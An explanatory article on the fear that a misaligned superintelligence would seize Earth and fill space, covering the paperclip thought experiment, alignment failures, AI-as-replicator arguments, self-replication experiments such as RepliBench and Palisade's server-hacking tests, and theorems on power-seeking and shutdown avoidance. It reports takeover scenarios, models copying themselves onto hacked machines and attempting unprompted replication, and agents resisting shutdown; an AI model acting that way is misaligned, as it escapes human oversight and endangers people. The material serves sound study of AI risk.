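# The Fear That AI Will Spread Across the Universe as a New Form of Life

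## What is the fear that AI will tile the universe?

Some people who study the long-term risks of artificial intelligence (AI) fear that a sufficiently capable system would take control of Earth and then spread through space. In their scenario, an AI far more capable than humans has a goal that nobody meant to give it. It gets rid of the people who could interfere, turns the planet's matter into machinery, and sends out spacecraft that build more machinery wherever they arrive. Over many millions of years, it remakes every star system it can reach. To "tile the universe" means to fill all reachable space with copies of one thing, or with structures serving one goal, as identical tiles cover a floor. Some people describe such a system as a new form of life because it would take in matter and energy and make copies of itself.

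The scenario grew out of a thought experiment about paperclips. It is a chain of reasoning about machines that do not yet exist, and nobody has observed anything like it.

### The basic terms

In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, defined a superintelligence as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, including scientific creativity and social skills. This definition excludes the chess computer Deep Blue, which was clever in only one domain. It also excludes the scientific community, which is too loosely joined to be a single intellect that someone could hold a conversation with. Bostrom's definition would include a mind grown from brain tissue, but in the debate over tiling, "superintelligence" means an AI far more capable than humans at nearly every intellectual task.

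A misaligned AI has goals that differ from those its makers intended, but it need not be malicious. A final goal is one an agent pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is one it pursues only as a means to another goal. If an AI's final goal were to cure a disease, acquiring laboratories and electricity would be instrumental goals.

Talk of what an AI "wants" is shorthand. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI risk, explained it in mechanical terms in a podcast interview, MIRI's *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on “AI: Racing Toward the Brink”* (2018). He described a paperclip-making AI as a system that repeatedly works out which course of action leads to the most paperclips and then takes it. Such a system doesn't need feelings about paperclips or an opinion about whether they are worth having.

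AI takeover means AI systems gaining control over humanity's future against human wishes. A takeover does not have to involve space, since an AI could seize Earth and stay there.

### Paperclips

In March 2003 Yudkowsky posted a message to the Extropians mailing list, a discussion group for people interested in radical future technology. He wrote about hostile AIs that would have no humanlike qualities beyond raw intelligence and would use it to make endless paperclips. He mentioned the paperclips in passing and did not explain how an AI would come to have such a goal.

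Bostrom gave the example its familiar form in a paper he presented at a conference that summer. In his version, a well-meaning team of programmers makes a serious mistake in designing the goal system of a superintelligence, whose top goal turns out to be making paperclips. The superintelligence then starts transforming "first all of earth and then increasing portions of space into paperclip manufacturing ...".

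Bostrom also gave reasons why nothing would stop such a superintelligence. Its planning ability and inventions might leave it without rivals, able to kill other agents, persuade them or block their interference. He expected it to quickly develop weapons that could disarm a nuclear power, and von Neumann probes, which are spacecraft that build copies of themselves from material they find at their destination. He also argued that it would keep its goal of making paperclips, because an agent will see that changing its top goal makes the original goal less likely to be achieved. By the same reasoning, he concluded that a superintelligence that starts out friendly can be relied on to stay friendly. He judged that the overall risk to humanity would be lowest if people built a superintelligence as soon as possible, with great care, because it could help against other dangers.

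The later literature made the goal exact. Yudkowsky, in *Paperclip maximizer*, describes an agent whose utility, the score by which it ranks outcomes, is linear in the number of paperclips times the number of seconds each one lasts, over the lifetime of the universe. If paperclip *i* lasts for *t*ᵢ seconds, the score is

U = *t*₁ + *t*₂ + *t*₃ + …

with one term for every paperclip that ever exists. The trillionth paperclip adds as much as the first if it lasts as long, and a paperclip that lasts ten years counts for ten times as much as one that lasts a year. An agent with this score is a maximiser: it always prefers more of some quantity and has no point at which it has enough. It need not be all-knowing. It only has to prefer, of any two actions it has evaluated, the one that it expects to lead to more paperclips.

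Many people find it hard to believe that something so clever would do something so pointless. The usual answer is the orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom (2012) put forward with some caveats in *The Superintelligent Will*: more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. Yudkowsky defended it in the MIRI interview by imagining a visitor from another dimension who offers humanity a million dollars' worth of resources for each paperclip. People would work out how to make a great many, and they would keep growing food and doing research, because a starving or ignorant civilisation makes fewer paperclips. An AI that wanted paperclips for their own sake could follow the same plans just as competently. This is a good argument that such a mind is possible, but it doesn't show how likely anyone is to build one. Yudkowsky also allowed that some agents, including humans,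 may change their values as they become smarter.

### Smiling faces

Yudkowsky's other well-known example came from a 2001 proposal by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard, who suggested training simple machines to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language, and then hard-wiring what they had learned into more intelligent machines as their basic values. In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a chapter in a 2008 book on global catastrophes, Yudkowsky asked whether the galaxy would end up tiled with tiny molecular pictures of smiley-faces if such a machine became a superintelligence.

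Hibbard (2006), who had seen a draft of Yudkowsky's chapter, responded in *Reply to AIRisk*. He accused Yudkowsky of contradicting himself by assuming an AI intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too unintelligent to tell a smiley-face from a human face. He pointed out that even simple neural networks could learn the difference.

Yudkowsky replied in *Magical Categories* (2008) that it is easy to build a system that tells two things apart, but hard to build one that sorts them as its makers want. Suppose the makers train a system on three smiles, marked as positive, and some frowns, cats, a boat and a car, marked as negative. Years later it comes across a molecular smiley-face. One rule that fits all the training examples counts this as a smile, and another that also fits them all does not. A 256-by-256 black-and-white image has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible images and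 2^(2^65,536) rules for dividing them into smiles and everything else. No training set that people could assemble would narrow these rules down to one.

On this account, the superintelligence knows that a molecule is not a face, but it would still make such molecules if they satisfied its goal. Its makers would get no warning, because a weak AI can obtain smiles only by pleasing people, so it looks well behaved until it has other means. Even a perfect concept of a human smile would not solve the problem, because a superintelligence could fix human faces into permanent smiles and start copying them.

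The reply addresses the contradiction that Hibbard alleged, but it gives less support for the claim that training would go wrong in this way. As Yudkowsky noted, the rule a system picks depends on its inductive bias (its built-in tendency to favour some patterns over others). Counting the possible rules does not reveal that bias. He illustrated this kind of training failure with a story, which he said might not be true, about an army neural network that was supposed to find tanks but learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones.

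### From paperclips to squiggles

Yudkowsky told Harris in the MIRI interview that he worried about an AI that ends up with a "randomly rolled utility function", which happens to be best satisfied by a tiny molecular shape resembling a paperclip. He regards the popular version of the story, in which a factory owner tells an AI to make paperclips and it turns the whole universe into them, as a distortion. He thinks the people at leading laboratories are not foolish enough to order paperclips, but that they lack a reliable way to put any particular goal into a system and keep it there, so the system may come out of its development with some other goal. Paperclips stood for any such goal that would be worthless even to someone with very broad ideas about what is valuable.

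AI safety researchers call the two readings outer alignment failure, in which the makers specify the wrong goal, and inner alignment failure, in which they specify one goal and training produces another. LessWrong is an online forum where much of this debate has taken place, and its wiki entry *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly “Paperclip maximizer”)* gives inner alignment failure as the intended lesson. The wiki's editors replaced "paperclip" with "squiggle", something nobody would ask for, because so many readers thought the old name referred to an AI told to make paperclips.

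The credit for the idea also changed. An older version of the entry, the LessWrong wiki's *Paperclip maximizer*, credited only Bostrom. The edit history of the Alignment Forum wiki's *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")* shows that editors first changed the credit to conversations between Bostrom and Yudkowsky around 2003, and later to Yudkowsky's message on the mailing list.

The written record only partly supports the correction. Yudkowsky's message of March 2003 doesn't explain where the goal came from, while Bostrom's paper of the same year attributes it to a mistake by programmers, so the "wrong goal" reading dates from the first full telling of the story. But Yudkowsky was certainly worried about goals going astray in training by 2006, when Hibbard answered his draft. The difference matters because careful wording would remove the danger if it came only from careless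 orders, but would not be enough if training can produce goals that nobody chose.

### The scenario since 2025

The fullest recent version of this fear is in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at MIRI. They mean the title literally, but according to *Book Review*, a largely sympathetic assessment, they claim only that everyone dies if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything close to current techniques, under anything like present conditions. The reviewer would add "probably" to that claim.

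The story in the ninth chapter of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* ends in space. In *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?*, on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares defend this ending as their best guess at what physics permits. Their superintelligence boils the oceans to cool its machines. It repurposes stars, perhaps by drawing out their hydrogen and fusing it in reactors that waste less of the energy, and it runs computers the size of stars. Hundreds of millions of years later, still expanding, it may meet aliens. Yudkowsky and Soares grant that each of these technologies is speculative, but they are much more confident that the consequences of a rogue superintelligence would very likely extend beyond one planet.

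In this version, the AI fills space with industry and computing that serve its goals, whatever those turn out to be, rather than with paperclips. This is tiling in the looser sense.

The argument has also spread beyond specialists. Huntington (2026), a physician reviewing the book for the journal *Family Medicine*, restates its starting point for doctors, which is that the danger lies in the next phase of AI, not in current systems, and that superintelligence is coming because people are giving AI the task of developing more advanced AI. Others accept the danger but question whether the universe would become uniform. Venkat Arun, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, agrees that a system indifferent to human life would be catastrophic for humanity. But he suggests that relentless paperclip production might give rise to rogue machines that copy themselves and evolve, much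 as some viruses may have begun as escaped pieces of a cell's genetic material. These machines could explore, come into conflict and perhaps develop culture.

### The argument in five steps

Most versions of the scenario rely on the same chain of events:

1. Someone builds a superintelligence.
2. Its goals reward unlimited resources, so that more matter and energy always serve them better.
3. Humans lose control of it.
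4. It runs an industry that needs no humans, from mines and power stations to the factories that make its own parts.
5. It spreads through space.

Each step can fail even if the others hold, so the whole scenario is at most as likely as its least likely step. Governments might forbid the first step, or it might prove harder than expected. At the second, a system might have a goal that it can finish, although many researchers expect even modest goals to make extra resources useful, a thesis known as instrumental convergence. People might keep the ability to correct a superintelligence or switch it off. An AI that defeated humanity might still depend on power grids and chip factories that only humans knew how to run, in which case it would soon stop working. And an AI that ruled Earth might find interstellar travel impossible or not worth the resources.

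The LessWrong wiki describes a variant of this chain in which society has already handed most of its work to machines, and an AI of barely general ability takes over the rest with some narrow trick. That would weaken the first step but leave the others in place. The third step makes the story frightening, since a superintelligence under human direction might also settle the galaxy. Yudkowsky counts a happy intergalactic civilisation among the more ambitious aims of alignment research.

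Most AI catastrophes that people discuss stop at the third step or earlier. Turchin and Denkenberger, in *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, find that different kinds of catastrophe dominate at each level of AI power, and many need no superintelligence. A terrorist who uses AI to design a pathogen, for example, has not reached even the first step. Expert surveys usually leave out space as well. The 2023 survey that New Humanist cites in an article on fears of superintelligence asked about human extinction or permanent disempowerment, and either could happen without AI leaving Earth. A researcher who gives a high figure in such a survey has expressed a view about losing control on Earth, and may have no view about whether AI would spread through space.

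## In what sense would AI be a new form of life?

The phrase "new form of life" combines two separate claims about AI. One is that a future AI would be an agent, a system that chooses its actions to bring about some goal. The other is that AI systems would form a population of replicators, things that make copies of themselves from their surroundings, and that natural selection would shape them as it shapes bacteria. Bacteria replicate without making plans. Bostrom's paperclip-making superintelligence is an agent, but it could be a single machine without offspring. It would have reason to destroy any copy it did make whose goal was no longer to make paperclips.

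Both agents and replicators could fill space. An agent spreads because it expects more territory to serve its goal. Replicators spread because the variants that make the most copies become the most common, whether or not any of them wants to spread. Showing that AI systems have no desires would therefore answer only the claim about agents.

### Machines that reproduce

In his 2017 book *Life 3.0*, MIT physicist Max Tegmark defines life broadly enough to include machines, as a process that can retain its complexity and replicate, whatever its material. He sorts living things by how much of themselves they can redesign. In Life 1.0, such as bacteria, evolution sets both the hardware (the body) and the software (the rules that turn what the body senses into behaviour). In Life 2.0, chiefly humans, evolution still sets the body, but individuals rewrite much of their software by learning languages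 and skills. Life 3.0 would also design its own hardware, which nothing on Earth does yet. Today's AI models help with programming, but people decide which models to train and run the factories that make the chips.

The mathematician John von Neumann had worked out in the late 1940s what a machine would need in order to reproduce. It seems that a machine must be more complicated than anything it builds, so that each generation would be simpler than the last. Von Neumann showed that this is wrong with a design in four parts:

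1. A constructor builds any machine whose description it receives, using parts from its surroundings.
2. A copier duplicates descriptions.
3. A controller operates the constructor and the copier in the right order.
4. A description specifies the constructor, the copier and the controller.

In von Neumann's design for a self-reproducing machine, the controller first has the constructor follow a description to build a new constructor, copier and controller. Then it has the copier duplicate the description, and puts the duplicate into the new machine. Because the machine uses the description first as instructions and then as data to copy, the description doesn't have to contain a description of itself, which would have to contain another, and so on without end. Living cells use DNA in the same two ways, although von Neumann devised his scheme before anyone knew the structure of DNA. He also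 saw how such machines could evolve. If the description includes some extra device, the offspring will have it too, and a chance change to that part of the description will pass to all later generations.

A language model has some of these parts. Its weights, the numbers set in training that determine how it responds, serve as a description. Any computer can copy the file that holds them, and the software that lets a model take actions can act as the controller. But a model has no constructor, because it cannot build the computer it runs on. In this respect it resembles a virus, which carries its own description but relies on a cell to build copies of it.

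### Selection without a goal

Evolution requires more than copying. The biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions for natural selection: individuals must differ, offspring must resemble their parents, and some variants must leave more offspring than others.

Suppose a network holds 100 programs. Ten are "greedy" variants that each leave three programs in the next round, and the other ninety leave one each. The next round has 30 greedy programs out of 120, so their share has risen from 10 to 25 per cent. It then rises to 50 per cent, and then to 75. The Price equation, a general formula for such changes, takes this form when copies are exact:

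Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄

Here z is a trait, w is the number of copies an individual leaves, and a bar marks an average. Cov(w, z), the covariance, measures how much the trait and the number of copies vary together. The formula has no term for a program's goals. If z is 1 for a greedy program and 0 for any other, the first round gives 0.18 / 1.2 = 0.15, which is the rise from 10 to 25 per cent.

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023), by the director of the Center for AI Safety, warns that the most influential AIs will probably be selfish. Its first premise is that competition between companies and between armies will weaken safety measures, so natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development. Its second is that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour, meaning behaviour that helps something propagate at the expense of others, with or without any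 intention. In one example, a company replaces the instruction "don't break the law" with "don't get caught breaking the law". Its AI has more options than a law-abiding rival, so it will tend to do better, and other companies will copy it. AI generations could also be very short, so a great deal of selection could fit into a human lifetime.

Today's models meet Lewontin's conditions, at least loosely. They vary because many companies train models, and bturtel's *Darwin's LLMs* points to the millions of experiments and fine-tunes (versions with extra training) that developers run, each slightly different. They inherit traits because a fine-tuned model keeps most of what the original had, and even a model trained from scratch reuses earlier designs and data. Traits can also pass between models. *Darwin's LLMs* describes an experiment by researchers at Anthropic, an AI company, in which a model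 with a preference for owls passed it on to another model through training data consisting only of numbers. Models also reproduce at different rates, because people copy some widely and abandon others.

These conditions are easy to meet, however. Hendrycks applies them to web browsers, which nobody expects to take over. Chrome spread, Internet Explorer died out, and Microsoft rebuilt its own browser on the technology underlying Chrome. He sees danger when selection acts on agents, which can adapt their behaviour and affect the world directly. His warning therefore depends on both selection, which would give AIs selfish tendencies, and agency, which would give them the power to act on those tendencies.

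### Breeding and going feral

*The Selfish Machine?*, by the philosophers Boudry and Friederich, replies to Hendrycks by comparing AI to domestic animals, which also meet Lewontin's conditions. Dogs vary, pass on their traits and leave different numbers of puppies, yet many breeds are meek and obedient because people kept aggressive animals from breeding. Boudry and Friederich think Hendrycks starts from a minimal definition of natural selection, which covers breeding, and then draws conclusions that follow only for blind selection in the wild. They propose asking who controls reproduction. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing with other language models in the wild. People still decide which AI systems to develop, release and delete.

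Engineers often redesign AI systems in large leaps and borrow ideas across product lines, whereas natural selection mostly works through small changes passed from parent to offspring. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, argues in *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* that all of an animal's abilities evolved to serve its survival, because an animal that fails to keep itself alive passes nothing on. He contrasts this with machine learning, which selects among parameters and training procedures and produces systems that have never had to keep themselves alive.

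Boudry and Friederich do not claim that domesticated AI would be safe. Some breeders want vicious dogs, and an army might select AI systems for lethality. They also consider an AI that understands how people are selecting it and hides its selfishness. They answer that such an AI must already be selfish before it has a motive to hide anything, so deception cannot explain where the selfishness came from. This is a fair reply to the evolutionary argument, but, as they acknowledge, it does not rule out an AI whose training produced a bad goal by some other route.

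They agree with Hendrycks about what would happen if AIs "went feral", copying themselves and competing for computing power and money without human supervision. Boudry later went further in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026). He calls natural selection a proven way to produce selfish and aggressive creatures and considers it a better-founded worry than instrumental convergence, which depends on contested ideas about how thinking relates to motivation.

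The remaining disagreement is about how near that point is. In a 2026 paper in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels warned of "evolvable AI". The abstract in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI* distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. A statement from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, adds that evolvable AI could pass on what it has learned and improve itself by design, whereas organisms have to wait for useful mutations. The three recommend absolute and centralised human control over the reproduction of AI systems.

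Boudry answered in the same journal that AI remains thoroughly domesticated. *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) argued that breeding can fail as well, because people can judge a complex AI only by its behaviour, and no amount of testing will reliably reveal a rare but catastrophic fault. Boudry's *What Does AI Want?* pointed out that dog breeders also selected by behaviour and appearance for thousands of years without knowing anything about genes.

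That comparison is limited, because a dog with a rare fault may bite someone, while a program with a rare fault might copy itself to many machines before anyone notices. The NESS (2026), a sceptics' blog, adds that nobody has ever bred an animal more intelligent than its breeders. Still, Müller and colleagues have given a reason why control might fail, not evidence that it is failing. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, point out that regulators have no agreed way to measure when a system has become evolvable enough to need special controls.

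### Technology or rival species?

Elad Gil, a technology investor, distinguishes AI as a technology from AI as a species. As a technology, AI could help someone release a virus or shut down a power grid, but humanity would survive, since in the worst case people could turn off every data centre. AI would become something like a species if it could write improved versions of itself and those versions multiplied. Many would be harmless, but Gil expects "greedy" variants that seek more computing power and energy to outbreed the rest. A second breakthrough, in robotics, would let AIs build their own factories and compete with humans for land and minerals. Until then, an AI that killed everyone would not survive either. Gil calls this new species sentient, but his argument doesn't depend on this, because greedy variants would outbreed the others even if none of them felt anything.

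*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues in Noema magazine, argues that it is bad biology to assume, as people often do when they talk of rival species, that the more intelligent one wins. Species depend on one another, with no top or bottom. In the Late Devonian period, plants spread and changed the atmosphere, which probably helped cause a mass extinction that killed many animals more intelligent than any plant. The article adds that AI does not compete with people for resources, since people supply its energy and chips, and that a superintelligence would presumably want to preserve the humans it relied on. Richards and colleagues consider cooperation more likely than conflict.

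The Devonian example undermines the idea of a ladder of intelligence, but it supports the fear of replicators. Plants helped to wipe out animals simply by spreading, without hostile intentions or greater intelligence. The expectation of cooperation also holds only while AI depends on humans. Richards and colleagues accept that a fully automated economy would end that dependence, though they think such an economy is a long way off.

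Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist at Microsoft, objects to treating AI as a creature. His 2023 New Yorker essay, *There Is No A.I.*, describes large AI models as a new form of collaboration between people, because they recombine text and images that people made. He regards AI as a tool and thinks that people who treat it as an alien mind will manage it badly. His view usefully counters the picture of AI as an invader and keeps responsibility with the people who build and use it. But a program that people made could still spread, as Arun's comparison of rogue machines with viruses suggests.

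"New life" need not imply rivalry between humans and AI. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025) examines whether the two could merge into a single evolutionary individual, much as simpler cells once combined to form complex ones.

### Can AI models copy themselves?

A feral population could begin only if AI systems could reproduce without human help, an ability researchers have started to measure. BGR's *AI can now replicate itself* (February 2025) reports an early test in which researchers at Fudan University in China told two models to copy themselves and gave them the software tools to do it. One model succeeded in five of ten trials and the other in nine.

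Later in 2025, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, published a set of tests called *RepliBench*. It divides self-replication into four abilities: obtaining a model's weights, obtaining money or computing power, getting a copy to run on new machines, and keeping it running there without humans regaining control. *RepliBench* has 86 tasks in 20 groups, which the researchers gave to five leading models.

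The best model scored above 50 per cent in 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, and in 9 when the researchers counted only the hardest versions of the tasks. The score is the chance of at least one success in ten attempts, so a model that succeeds at a task about 7 per cent of the time would score 50 per cent on it. No model got past the kind of identity checks banks use. The researchers concluded that the models posed no credible threat of self-replication at the time but were improving quickly. In the third quarter of 2025, the UK AI Security Institute still found leading models better at acquiring money and computing power than at setting up copies and keeping them running. It also cautioned that even a perfect score would not prove that a model could replicate in the real world, or that it would try to without being told.

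RepliBench tested each ability separately, but Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) tested the whole sequence in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. At Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, they told models to break into a deliberately weak server and set up a working copy of a model there. Models from the Chinese company Alibaba's Qwen family copied themselves. The Claude and GPT models had no access to their own weights, so they installed a Qwen model instead.

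| Model | What it copied | All runs | Runs without a refusal | Working copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Itself | 124 | 47 | 9 (19%) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Itself | 26 | 25 | 0 (0%) |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Itself | 31 | 31 | 4 (13%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 59 | 48 | 16 (33%) |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | A Qwen model | 36 | 36 | 2 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | A Qwen model | 40 | 36 | 29 (81%) |
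| GPT-5 (August 2025) | A Qwen model | 50 | 47 | 0 (0%) |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | A Qwen model | 82 | 36 | 12 (33%) |

The percentages exclude runs in which the model refused. Qwen3.5-122B and GPT-5.4 refused more than half the time, and counting every run would lower their rates to about 7 and 15 per cent. Rates still rose steeply within each company's models, with Claude going from 6 to 81 per cent in nine months.

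Copies could also make further copies. In one demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes before the researchers stopped it. In repeated laboratory runs with Qwen3.5-122B, the success rate was 9 per cent when a first copy tried to make a second, and 6 per cent when the second tried to make a third. A population grows only if each copy leaves more than one successor on average. At a 9 per cent success rate, each copy would have to make at least 12 attempts to achieve that, against machines that were just as easy to break into.

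Self-replication would be harder on real networks. Security expert Jamieson O'Reilly, quoted in Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, compared the test servers to soft jelly and said that a company with even moderate monitoring would probably notice 100 gigabytes moving through its network. Smaller models would be easier to hide. According to The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*, Anthropic reported in October 2026 that small models could carry out the separate steps of spreading through poorly secured household devices, such as smart ovens and television boxes, but struggled to complete the whole sequence. GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed it in simplified tests. Anthropic expected small models to complete the sequence on their own by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at the same rate.

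The researchers in the Palisade experiment had told the models to copy themselves, so Müller and colleagues overstate the result when they cite it as a case of unauthorised self-copying. There is some evidence that models try to copy themselves without being told to. Air and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Zhang and others in which more than half of the models tested tried to replicate under operational pressure when they had access to a cluster of machines. However, these attempts took place in settings that researchers had arranged.

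The Palisade copies also lacked variation, one of Lewontin's conditions, because each inherited its parent's weights unchanged. Boudry and Friederich note that most computer viruses lack it too, and spread widely without evolving. To evolve, a feral population of AIs would need some source of variation, such as copies that retrained themselves.

### Copying software and building computers

All of these experiments began with computers that people had already built and connected to electricity. Qwen3.5-122B needed two specialised processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each, which few machines have. Albeu's *Mungesa e qasjes së qëndrueshme në serverë pengon agjentët e IA-së*, an Albanian report from December 2026 relaying a TechCrunch article, describes getting and paying for servers as major obstacles to self-copying outside the laboratory. Matthew Gray, a researcher at MIRI, told TechCrunch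 that unauthorised copying might be more likely inside AI companies, where suitable machines are already running.

Even a program that overcame these obstacles could occupy only the computers that exist. It could do great damage there, but it would stop multiplying when it ran out of suitable machines. To grow further, it would need the missing part of von Neumann's design, a constructor, which for a computer means mines, power stations and chip factories, along with machines to build and repair them. A replicating spacecraft would have to carry the means to make all of this from the rock and metal at its destination.

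## Why would an AI seek ever more matter and energy?

Building mines and chip factories on other worlds would take enormous effort, and an agent would do it only if it expected the results to serve its goal. Very few of the goals people might give an AI are about other worlds. The usual explanation of why an AI would go there anyway is instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals would seek the same means, such as survival and resources.

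The argument began with *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), in which Stephen Omohundro, a computer scientist, claimed that even a chess-playing robot would be dangerous unless it was designed very carefully. He said that advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives", meaning tendencies they will have unless something explicitly counteracts them. He later summarized the drive for resources in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016): if your goal is to play good chess, and more resources would help you play better, you should try to get more resources. The same reasoning applies to most other goals. In *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), Omohundro added a separate motive for spreading out. A system can protect itself by making copies and placing them far apart, so that no single accident destroys them all.

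Bostrom took up the idea in 2012 but disliked the word "drive", because it suggests an urge. Most people fill out a tax return to save themselves trouble, without feeling any urge to do it. He called an instrumental goal convergent if achieving it would improve an agent's chances of reaching its final goal, for a wide range of final goals and situations. He concluded that many intelligent agents would probably pursue such goals. The five he listed are survival, keeping one's final goals, becoming more intelligent, developing better technology and acquiring resources.

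### Regions the agent does not care about

These were arguments in words. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, turned the part about resources into a mathematical model with three main assumptions:

1. The universe consists of a finite number of regions, and what happens in one region affects another only through the resources the agent holds.
2. At each step, the agent divides its resources among the regions and takes an action in each. Actions can use up resources or produce new ones.
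3. The agent scores the final state of each region, adds up the scores, and follows the strategy with the highest total.

The model also needs the idea of a "cheap lunch", a course of action in one region that gives back everything it uses and produces something extra. Making solar panels takes energy, for example, but the panels eventually collect more than it took to make them.

Let *u* be the best total the agent can achieve in all the other regions without taking anything from region *i*. Benson-Tilsen and Soares proved three theorems:

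- **Theorem 1.** If the agent is indifferent to region *i*, and a cheap lunch there is compatible with an optimal strategy, then at least one optimal strategy draws new resources from region *i*.
- **Theorem 2.** If those resources would let the agent score more than *u* elsewhere, then every optimal strategy draws resources from region *i*.
- **Theorem 3.** Suppose the agent does care about region *i*, but its best and worst possible states differ in score by only Δ*u*. Every optimal strategy still draws resources from it if they would let the agent score more than *u* + Δ*u* elsewhere.

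Suppose an agent can score 100 in the rest of the universe without touching Earth, and nothing that happens to Earth changes its score by more than 10. If Earth's resources would raise its score elsewhere to 115, every optimal strategy uses them. If they would raise it to only 105, Theorem 3 does not apply, and the agent may leave Earth alone.

The theorems guarantee only that the agent takes something. To illustrate how much it might take, Benson-Tilsen and Soares describe a toy "Bit Universe", in which each region is a row of cells containing 0 or 1. The agent can burn a cell, which ruins it permanently and yields one unit of energy, or spend one unit to flip a cell. It wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it values. Suppose it values region A, which has four 0s, and is indifferent to region B, which also has four cells. Using A alone, it has to burn two cells to flip the other two,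 for a score of 2. The optimal strategy is to burn all four cells in B and use the energy to flip everything in A, for a score of 4.

Giving B some value does not protect it either. The agent then turns many of B's cells into 1s and burns the rest, whatever B's inhabitants would have preferred.

The physicist Frank Tipler argued that resources are so abundant in space that powerful machines would leave humanity alone. Benson-Tilsen and Soares reply that an agent could use both Earth and the asteroids. It would spare Earth only if stripping it took more resources than it yielded, and each square metre of land receives about 10 million joules of sunlight a day. They give a similar answer to people who expect AI to prefer trade. Their agent trades only while trade brings in more than force would, so humans would have to stay strong enough to make force the worse option.

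Benson-Tilsen and Soares describe their theorems as mathematically easy, and the results depend mostly on the assumptions. They acknowledge that no real system could find the best of all possible strategies, and that their model handles self-preservation only crudely because it places the agent outside the universe it acts on. The model also doesn't deal properly with rivals of similar strength.

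### Keeping options open

The regional model describes one agent with one goal. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) asked what is best for most goals in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They used Markov decision processes, a standard model in which an agent moves between a finite number of states and receives a reward in each. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy collects the most reward. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by the discount rate γ, which is between 0 and 1, so a higher γ gives future rewards more weight.

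Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V* is the total discounted reward that an optimal policy collects starting from state s. R(s) is the reward for being in s, which the agent can no longer influence, and E is an average over possible reward functions. The factor in front converts the total into an average per step. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in one state has a power of 1/2, and an agent that can settle in the better of two states has a power of 2/3.

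They also had to define "most reward functions", since there are infinitely many. They took any reward function and shuffled which states get which rewards. Suppose a machine can end up switched off, in room A or in room B, and the three outcomes have rewards of 1, 2 and 3 in some order. There are six possible orders, and being switched off is best in only two. If there are 1,000 rooms instead of two, being switched off is best in only one of every 1,001 orders.

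Their main result, Theorem 6.13, generalises this example. It assumes a finite set of states and an agent that maximises its long-run average reward, with no discounting. If one set of long-run outcomes contains a copy of another, and certain symmetry conditions hold, then at least as many shuffled reward functions favour the larger set as the smaller one. Switching a machine off usually leads to a single state it cannot leave, so optimal policies tend to avoid it. For the same reason, most reward functions in Pac-Man make it best to stay alive, even though few resemble the game's real score.

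This is a good reason to expect an optimal agent to resist being switched off, but less reason to expect it to accumulate resources endlessly. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that agents that care about the distant future would tend to gather resources at the expense of others. In their own measure of power, extra options soon add little. With random rewards between 0 and 1, an agent that can settle in any of *n* states has a power of *n*/(*n* + 1), which is 0.99 for 100 states and 0.999 for 1,000. How much an agent gains from more resources depends on its goal, however, and a goal that rewards every additional star equally has no such ceiling.

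### Which goals lead to cosmic expansion?

Consider three agents, each able to send probes to other stars.

The first is a maximiser whose utility is proportional to the resources it controls. It stops expanding only when reaching the next star would use more resources than the star would provide.

The second has the goal of making 1,000 paperclips. Its utility is 1 if at least 1,000 exist and 0 if they don't, so it maximises its confidence that it has succeeded. After making and counting them, it is 99.9 per cent sure. Another inspection with better instruments would make it 99.99 per cent sure, raising its expected utility by 0.0009. Bostrom makes this point about an AI with the goal of making only 32 paperclips. If it gives up nothing by acquiring resources and has nothing better to do, it could keep acquiring them to test and retest its work.

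But all further inspections together cannot add more than 0.001, so a small penalty for using resources is enough to stop the agent. If the goal deducts 0.0001 for the resources used in each round, the agent carries out the round worth 0.0009 and skips the next, which is worth 0.00009. In 1956, the economist Herbert Simon proposed a different remedy, which was to accept any plan that passes a threshold instead of looking for the best one. Benson-Tilsen and Soares doubt that this would be safe, because one plan that passes the threshold is to build a powerful maximiser and let it do the job.

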